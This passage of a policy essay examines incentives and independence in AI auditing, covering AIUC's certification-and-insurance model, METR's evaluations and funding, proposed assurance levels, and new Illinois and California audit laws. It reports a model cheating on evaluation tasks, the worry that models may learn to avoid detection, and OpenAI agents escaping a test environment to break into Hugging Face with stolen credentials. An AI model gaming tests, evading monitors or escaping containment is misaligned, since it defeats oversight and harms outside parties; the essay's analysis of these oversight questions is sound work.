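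Kvist would object that this leaves out the largest penalty. He said that after heavy losses the insurers would stop working with AIUC, which would then go out of business. This is the best part of the company's reply, and it would make B far larger. But the fee arrives at once, while a serious claim may take years to appear or never come, so a young company that needs customers may give the fee more weight.

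The insurers have the most to lose and could check AIUC's work themselves, but for now they rely on AIUC, which doesn't supply the capital, to estimate the risk. Dattani explained that insurers have little data on losses from AI and can put AIUC's test results straight into their pricing models. The Institute for Law & AI has argued for mandatory liability insurance because it would put insurers' own capital behind risk assessments. AIUC's arrangement achieves this only if the insurers examine the tests closely enough to notice when they are too easy.

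The insurance also works only for clients that buy it, because certification and insurance are separate purchases. If a certified company buys no policy, its failures produce no insured losses. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, bought the first policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). When a certified company is uninsured, AIUC is much like the rating agencies, since it collects a fee and risks its reputation. The same article lists Moody's ratings among the models for AIUC's standard.

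### Who the policies protect

An auditor with a stake in insured losses has more reason to look for failures that a policy covers than for others. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks. Insurance Journal describes AIUC's product more broadly as liability coverage for AI vendors and their customers. Fortune's examples are a sales agent that exposes personal information and a financial assistant that misquotes tax rules.

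A liability policy normally pays when someone else has a claim against the policyholder, so these policies probably cover some harm to others, especially to the businesses that buy the agent. It is less clear whether they would cover harm to a stranger, such as the victim of a cyberattack that a criminal planned with the agent's help, because that depends on each policy's wording and exclusions. Cueto (2025), in *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance*, describes a competing product sold explicitly as third-party liability insurance.

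Harm to strangers is also where AIUC-1's requirements may be easiest to satisfy. Kvist said the most disputed part of the standard concerned harm to society, because a company that buys an agent may not care whether the agent also helps someone attack a third party. To its credit, AIUC included such requirements anyway. Zeltser warns, however, that documents alone can satisfy the requirements on societal harm and safety. Schellman does list outside testing under safety, so Zeltser's warning may apply more strongly to the societal requirements. If neither the buyer nor the insurer would pay for such harm, the main pressure to check for it carefully comes from AIUC's own principles and reputation.

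The $50 million ceiling limits the incentive in the same way, because an insurer loses no more from a billion-dollar disaster than from one that reaches the ceiling. The founders acknowledge that private insurers may not be able to cover the largest risks, and point to nuclear power, where American law caps the operators' liability and the government backs the rest.

### Is AIUC a self-created accreditor?

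AIUC's founders and investors set it up as a business, and its customers are the companies it certifies. No trade association of AI vendors appoints its board. The companies it certifies today neither founded nor control it, so it is not a self-created accreditor, at least for them.

AIUC's clients help write its rules. Dattani said that AIUC takes advice every quarter from the companies it certifies, as well as from researchers and buyers. TechIntelPro's *UiPath becomes founding contributor to AIUC-1 security standard* describes how UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, contributed to the standard before its audit. Schellman's *How UiPath Is Building Trust in Agentic AI with AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) recounts how UiPath then received its certificate. KPMG announced its certificate and its plan to join the consortium at the same time.

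Some advice from vendors is useful because they know which safeguards work, but AIUC can ignore a client's suggestion. The consortium also includes many buyers who would resist a weak standard. ACICS's members, by contrast, approved its standards and filled most of its council. If certified companies gained votes on the text of AIUC's standard or on individual certificates, AIUC would resemble ACICS much more closely.

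A company can legally sell an AI agent without AIUC-1 certification. Congress created the need for college accreditation, but insurers may be the first to create a need for certification of AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. As ordinary policies stop covering AI, a certificate that helps a company get separate coverage becomes more valuable. AIUC sells both the certificate and the coverage.

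ACICS had to satisfy a government department that could end its recognition, but no such body supervises AIUC's scheme as a whole. AIUC's partner insurers could stop backing its policies and buyers could stop asking for its certificates, but they would first have to notice that the standard had become less rigorous.

The answer could change if AIUC extends its method to the companies that train AI models, as its founders expect. A co-founder of Anthropic already owns part of AIUC through a personal investment, and Anthropic's deputy security chief has been deeply involved in shaping AIUC-1. These ties would not give Anthropic control of AIUC, but Anthropic would then be seeking approval from a company that its own people had helped to finance and advise.

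## Outside evaluation of the leading AI developers

AIUC certifies AI agents but does not yet examine how the companies behind the underlying models train and guard them. A few outside groups do part of that work. METR, a nonprofit whose former chief operating officer co-founded AIUC, studies whether frontier developers could lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behavior. These groups do not issue certificates. They examine a developer's unreleased models at its invitation, under a confidentiality agreement, and see what the developer agrees to show them.

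METR's record shows how much outside evaluation depends on an invitation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, without the developers' involvement. Anyone can download those models, so METR needed no permission to test them.

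### How METR tested an unreleased model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could give both versions tasks and read their answers and written reasoning, but could not inspect their internal workings. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

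GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR usually reports the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

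The contract also required METR to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing the report. METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusion or tone as a result. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

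After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that the tests were informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality, since a leak could help competitors or criminals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

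### Who pays the evaluators

METR's funding comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

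METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its evaluations. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its policy used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding.

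Barnes also named free use of the developers' models as a source of conflicting incentives, and METR still accepts it. METR could use donors' money to pay for models that are sold to the public, but only the developer can provide early access to an unreleased model.

Not every evaluator follows METR's rule on payment. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

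### What outside evaluation looked like at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had early or privileged access, and some government institutes had tried reading internal documents or models' written reasoning. Developers negotiated each contract separately and usually kept the terms secret. They could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published.

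The public learned little from the results. Developers release documents called system cards with new models, and these sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. Each assessment covered a model at one point in time, and developers often updated the model afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Few assessments covered safety culture or how managers decided to release a model.

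The survey also reports that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first true audits of frontier AI, and place it at the lowest of the levels they propose.

People with a stake in the field wrote this assessment. They include three people from METR, two from Apollo Research and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, although the paper states that authorship does not mean endorsing every claim. Evaluators benefit from a finding that developers should give them more access. But the paper also faults the quality of evaluators' tests and says that they, like the developers, seldom publish a detailed account of the threats they are testing for.

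METR has since gained deeper access. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from agents working inside AI companies. These projects went beyond testing a finished model, but each company could have declined to take part.

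Access also shapes how researchers design audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on auditing whole AI systems rather than single models. It found that the information and resources available to auditors significantly influenced audit design. About two-thirds of the works proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. The search ended in 2024 and fewer than a third of the works dealt with general-purpose or generative systems, so the review is only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

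### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months of testing, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
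| AAL-2 | Months of work with deeper access to systems, internal documents and staff | Sloppy safety work and selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years with full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
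| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if investment began soon. AAL-4 would need technology that does not yet exist. They intend it for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

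METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits the description of AAL-1, a level at which the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, much as ACICS did with its colleges' job-placement figures. A clean report is therefore useful mainly when the developer is honest. METR also noted in its report that if later models misbehave less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out.

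An audit's criteria matter as much as its depth. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a developer against regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own safety policies. A developer with a vague policy could pass even a thorough audit if the auditor had no stricter standard to apply.

### AVERI and the proposed independence rules

The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, former OpenAI employees founded AVERI to set standards for audits of AI models. AVERI's paper asks AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how good the auditors are. AVERI could do such studies itself, and its funding sources would then matter as much as METR's do.

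The paper's independence rules come mostly from financial auditing. The person leading an audit should own no direct equity in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any shares they hold. A stricter rule could leave too few auditors, because many experts once worked for a frontier developer and were partly paid in shares. Those whose former employer is still privately owned may be unable to sell their shares quickly. The paper would let recent employees work on narrow technical parts of an audit but not lead it. It leaves open how to treat someone who owns a developer's shares through an investment fund.

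An auditing firm's pay should not depend on the result of the audit, it should keep auditing apart from consulting, and no single client should supply a large part of its income. Other industries often limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few of them, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher one.

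METR would pass most of these tests easily because it charges developers nothing. But the rules on shares and fees would not have changed OpenAI's right to block parts of METR's report. To limit such restrictions, the paper proposes standard contracts, quick arbitration of disputes, and a practice from financial auditing in which an auditor draws a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Such a refusal would count against the developer only if it had agreed to an audit or a law required one.

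### What developers and evaluators write for themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, it is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. The developers are its members. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Decoder reports that the four companies and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for AI safety research, including work by independent researchers.

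The Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on outside assessments describes its members' practices but does not require anyone to be assessed. Developers' internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities first, then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate", which in practice the developer decides.

This is a weaker rulebook than the code that the for-profit business schools' association imposed on its members by 1920. But the forum also has much less power than that association later gained. It is a trade association with no accrediting arm, and a developer doesn't need its approval to sell a model.

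That could change even if the forum never issues a certificate. If auditors judge developers against industry best practice, and the developers' association writes down that practice, the developers will partly set the standard they are judged by. ACICS's members had similar influence when they voted on its standards.

The AI Evaluator Forum represents the evaluators. The event page for its public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum* from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, calls it a "collaborative network of leading independent AI evaluation organizations". Speakers at the launch included staff from METR, AVERI, the research organization RAND and SecureBio. The forum also released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at the launch. METR's *Careers* says METR contributed to the standard.

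AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues also cite its principles that payment should not depend on the findings and that evaluators should choose their own methods. The forum recommends the standard as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers. It therefore affects an evaluation only if the developer accepts those terms or the evaluator is willing to decline the work without them.

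Evaluators have less reason than school owners to weaken a standard, because a strict one gives them better access and makes their reports more credible. But they might write rules that suit themselves. A rule about disclosing dependence on fees, for example, does not hurt METR but might hurt a commercial competitor.

The evaluators' forum could still become a self-created accreditor like the one the for-profit colleges had, but with auditors approving other auditors. This could happen if the forum ran the accreditation program proposed by Brundage and colleagues, who want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" itself to establish it. The proposed "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval, would be a safeguard if it were set up at the same time as the program.

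Governments have begun writing norms too. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, issued a document on best practice for outside evaluators. Governments founded this network, rather than developers or evaluators, but its norms are also voluntary and only as enforceable as the contracts that adopt them.

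### Pressure through access and pressure through fees

A developer that pays its evaluator can threaten to hire a different one. Donors can remove that threat by funding the evaluator instead, as METR's have. But OpenAI could still end METR's access to its unreleased models, and donations could not restore it.

The two kinds of pressure also distort audits in different ways. An auditor who fears losing a fee is tempted to soften the verdict. Control over access can distort the audit before there is a verdict, because the developer decides which models the evaluator sees, which documents it reads and how many days it gets. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The report would be accurate, and checking the auditor's finances would reveal nothing wrong.

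ACICS could demand its colleges' records, but it depended on their dues. METR doesn't need AI developers' money, but it can't make them cooperate because they don't need its approval. A developer that stopped cooperating might lose some public trust, but it could release its next model as planned unless a law required an audit.

Although METR refuses fees, its income may still depend indirectly on developers' goodwill. Donors presumably support it partly because it sees what other researchers cannot, so if developers withdrew its access, it might later lose donations too. There is no sign that this has influenced METR's findings.

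Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which their trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. An evaluator paid from that fund would depend less on any one developer for money, but it would still need each developer's permission to see its models, and it might also have to satisfy the Forum.

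### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who know where to look and can explain what the evaluator finds. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can talk.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR's investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR published its report in late August.

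On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called the violations a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the violations.

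The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

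Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and METR accepts that developers need such rules. Judging the case requires knowing what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI would have punished a similar breach unrelated to safety. The public statements do not establish either.

Justified or not, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to speak openly. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, evaluators will learn less, even though no contract has changed and OpenAI may not have intended this effect.

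On October 22, less than two weeks after the dispute became public, METR published a critical review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had tested the system for three weeks. OpenAI's control over access did not prevent a critical report, and the company deserves some credit for allowing the tests. But the testers must have started before the dismissals became public, so the review cannot show how freely OpenAI's staff have talked to evaluators since. Outsiders also cannot count the reports developers have blocked, or the questions evaluators decided not to ask because they wanted to be invited back.

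## What the new AI audit laws require and reward

OpenAI could legally have denied METR access to its monitoring system. Illinois will limit that freedom from 2028, when the largest AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year or risk a fine. In September 2026, California adopted two milder laws, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any AI company to undergo an audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
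|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | The state designates IVOs under rules due by 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who writes the standard | The developer, on topics the law lists | IVOs propose methods, and a state agency identifies existing standards | Existing standard-setters, where suitable standards exist |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The company being assessed | The company being audited |
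| Who can remove the auditor | The developer, by hiring another | The state agency | The state agency, though complaints about accountants go to their licensing board |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for IVOs | Facts about the auditor |
| Benefit attached to passing | Less risk of a fine | Possible help in a lawsuit | None for the AI company |

### Illinois and the developer's own framework

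Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

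The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks, which includes a duty to follow its own framework. But the act only lists the topics a framework must cover, and the developer decides what to commit to on each. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider further safeguards. The second company is much less likely to fail its audit. Publication limits this problem a little, because outsiders can see when a framework is vague, and the developer must explain any material change to it within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", some of which the developers' own trade association may write.

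The act does not require the auditor to test a model, but it gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. METR has had to negotiate for such documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. If the two disagree about what is necessary, the act provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

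Illinois will not license auditors or keep a list of them. The developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier safety. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This last rule does not clearly cover personal investments, such as the Anthropic co-founder's stake in AIUC, but the audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it have.

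Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe its reasons as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain some. But an official who suspects that a redaction hides a failure rather than a trade secret may have to fight to see the original text.

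A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the duty begins. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an audit with deep internal access to cost, so a developer that skipped one audit might save as much as it paid in fines. Bad publicity would probably worry these companies more than the fine. A clean report gives no protection against lawsuits, so a developer gains much less from a lenient auditor than a college gained from a lenient accreditor. But a lenient auditor could still spare the developer a critical report, which could lead the attorney general to sue.

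The dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI draws attention to a gap in the act. The act protects safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor. Other Illinois law might protect an employee punished for speaking frankly to the auditor, but this act does not clearly do so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, names independent audits among the core elements that states should copy from one another and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The Illinois law fits that position because the state receives reports but does not examine models.

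### How California's legal shield shrank

California legislators first proposed a much larger reward. The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

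The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer, because neither intended the death. The committee thought this protection from liability would also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a company that knew of one might later appear to have caused the harm on purpose.

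Each private body would also have applied with its own plan for auditing products and developing standards, which the attorney general could not have modified. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one body, and each body would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The committee warned of a race to the bottom, in which the bodies would lower their standards to attract clients. Of the American proposals described here, this one came closest to the system that failed in for-profit education, because a private body would have both written and applied the standard, and its approval would have carried a very large benefit.

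The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and hoped the state would designate it as one of these bodies. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, itself included, were likely to qualify. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill wondered whether any other organization could. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. But it hoped to be designated under the bill, so legislators had reason to treat its advice on the qualifications with care.

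The legal benefit shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would write the standard | What approval or an audit would be worth in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The private body, in a plan the attorney general could not modify | A full defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The private body, within baseline rules from the attorney general | A presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could defeat |
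| July 2026 | A new state commission | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Final law, September 2026 | IVOs propose methods, and an agency identifies existing standards | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $50 million. Passing an audit would be worth about $50 million if it gave the developer a full defense, but only $5 million if it reduced the chance of losing from 10 to 9 percent. In the second case, the developer would still want to pass, but would have much less reason to search for an auditor who passes everyone.

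The final clause is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the signed law. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Read literally, the clause applies whether the company passed or failed the audit, so a victim could presumably use a bad report against the company. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so a state designation may add little to an audit's value in court.

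Courts may have been able to consider such audits anyway, in which case the final clause changes little. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the original shield, arguing that judges already decide whether a company followed reasonable standards.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group for software companies, expected a larger effect. It warned that companies would buy audits defensively, making a voluntary system compulsory in practice. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. The final law states that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but leaves open whether a jury may count the lack of an audit against a company.

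Legislators elsewhere have considered giving developers greater protection from lawsuits without requiring an audit. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes a separate Illinois proposal, SB 3444, from April 2026. It would limit lawsuits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Because the developer would publish its own reports, it would not need to find a lenient auditor.

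### How California will choose IVOs

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The agency has more control than the attorney general would have had under the bill's first version, because it writes the criteria itself and can revise them.

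An applicant must show that it has qualified staff and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions. These rules stop a company from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a different IVO the next year.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" to help identify standards and develop criteria. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to write a rule that suits only itself, but the companies may all prefer a standard that is cheap to meet. The engineers only advise the agency on its criteria, whereas ACICS's members had to approve its standards.

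BSA rightly objected that the criteria do not require an applicant to show a minimum level of experience, accreditation under a recognized scheme, or independent validation of its methods. The agency could add such requirements, but if it does not, an inexperienced auditor could hold the same designation as a very good one. BSA argued that customers and courts would trust the designation even though, under the law, it is not an endorsement of any AI system.

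Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence. The law does not require it to report how many companies it assessed or how many did badly. GAO could count how many schools the for-profit accreditors had turned away in the 1980s. California's reports may not allow a similar count, so a lenient IVO could be hard to spot. The first version of the bill would have required annual reporting on certifications.

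### The registry and the revolving door

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or perform a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

An auditor registers by submitting a description of its services, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It does not have to pass an examination. The state disclaims any endorsement, but the auditor must print its registration number on every advertisement, and some buyers will probably mistake the number for a mark of quality.

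The original bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after finishing an audit before accepting a job with the audited company, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The purpose was to prevent collusion, since an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to please the company. The final law bars job talks and job offers only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating with the company soon after signing the report.

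Legislators kept most of the rule for people moving from an audited company to an auditing firm. The firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Former employees without that responsibility can start at once. The looser rules will make it easier to find auditors in a field with few experts, but also easier for a developer to hire the auditors who know its weaknesses best.

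On other conflicts, the original text barred only financial interests, but the final text bars any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Auditors also may not evaluate systems or controls that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated". AIUC's staff help clients close gaps before AIUC tests their agents, so this rule could affect AIUC if it performed covered audits, depending on how much of a safeguard its staff had designed.

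Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead, including the AICPA's code of conduct. The AICPA now partners with AIUC on an AI certification, so accounting firms that audit AI may work under independence rules written by an organization with its own interest in that market. Unlike many other AI auditors, though, accountants have a license they can lose for misconduct.

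The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's access, which would help a reader judge how much the audit proves, but the law does not require the company to show the report to anyone. The auditor must keep its reports and supporting evidence for ten years, so investigators might be able to obtain them after a disaster.

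The registry may not have much to regulate at first. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) found that no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, included a yearly audit, but legislators removed it. SB 1119, a companion chatbot bill that would require audits, had passed the legislature by September 9.

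### Who wanted the California laws

Industry groups opposed SB 813 even when it offered companies near-immunity. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, also thought industry would have too little say, and wanted the state to build on ISO's work. The complaints about vague terms and industry's limited role both have some merit, because a company needs to know what it must do to pass, and developers know things that outsiders do not.

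As of July 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The Chamber objected that seven people could not understand every use of AI, from health care to finance. TechNet feared that each state would define good practice differently. On August 24 legislators removed the commission and its power to write standards, and stated that no company has to hire an IVO. BSA welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill, partly because it thought the state should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before designating anyone to perform them. BSA preferred risk-management programs and impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves.

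Removing the standards also removed part of what supporters had praised. In a June letter for the Omidyar Network, which funds work on technology and society, Deb (2026) endorsed both bills and praised a system in which California would set goals such as safety and privacy, and independent experts would verify that AI systems met them. The final law keeps the experts but does not require the state to set the goals. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. She also said that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

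Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, gave a more political reason for the law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office, says California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, the day Newsom signed them and ten days after the legislature's final vote on SB 813. It is a member of BSA, which had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The company still preferred federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, but thought California could help develop them. The endorsement suggests that a leading developer saw little to fear from the final version of SB 813, which no longer contained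 state-written standards.

### Other states, the European Union and Congress

Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a law directing the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. The law does not approve any IVOs or give AI companies any benefit.

Connecticut went further with a pilot program in which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. On May 27, the governor signed SB 5, which contained the original program (BillTrack50, 2026). The legislature also passed HB 5222, which replaces SB 5's section on IVOs with substantially similar terms (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

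According to Fathom, the state sets the safety goals and the IVOs develop the technical criteria for meeting them. AI companies can volunteer, and those that pass receive a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. This rewards passing more clearly than California's clause, which covers any audit under an identified standard. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from Connecticut's main business association, lists the pilot among the bill's sources of uncertainty for developers. The pilot is limited to five IVOs and includes an outside evaluation, so it is easier to monitor than a permanent system. The evaluators will recommend whether to continue it, and they could learn a lot by checking whether companies tend to choose the most lenient IVO.

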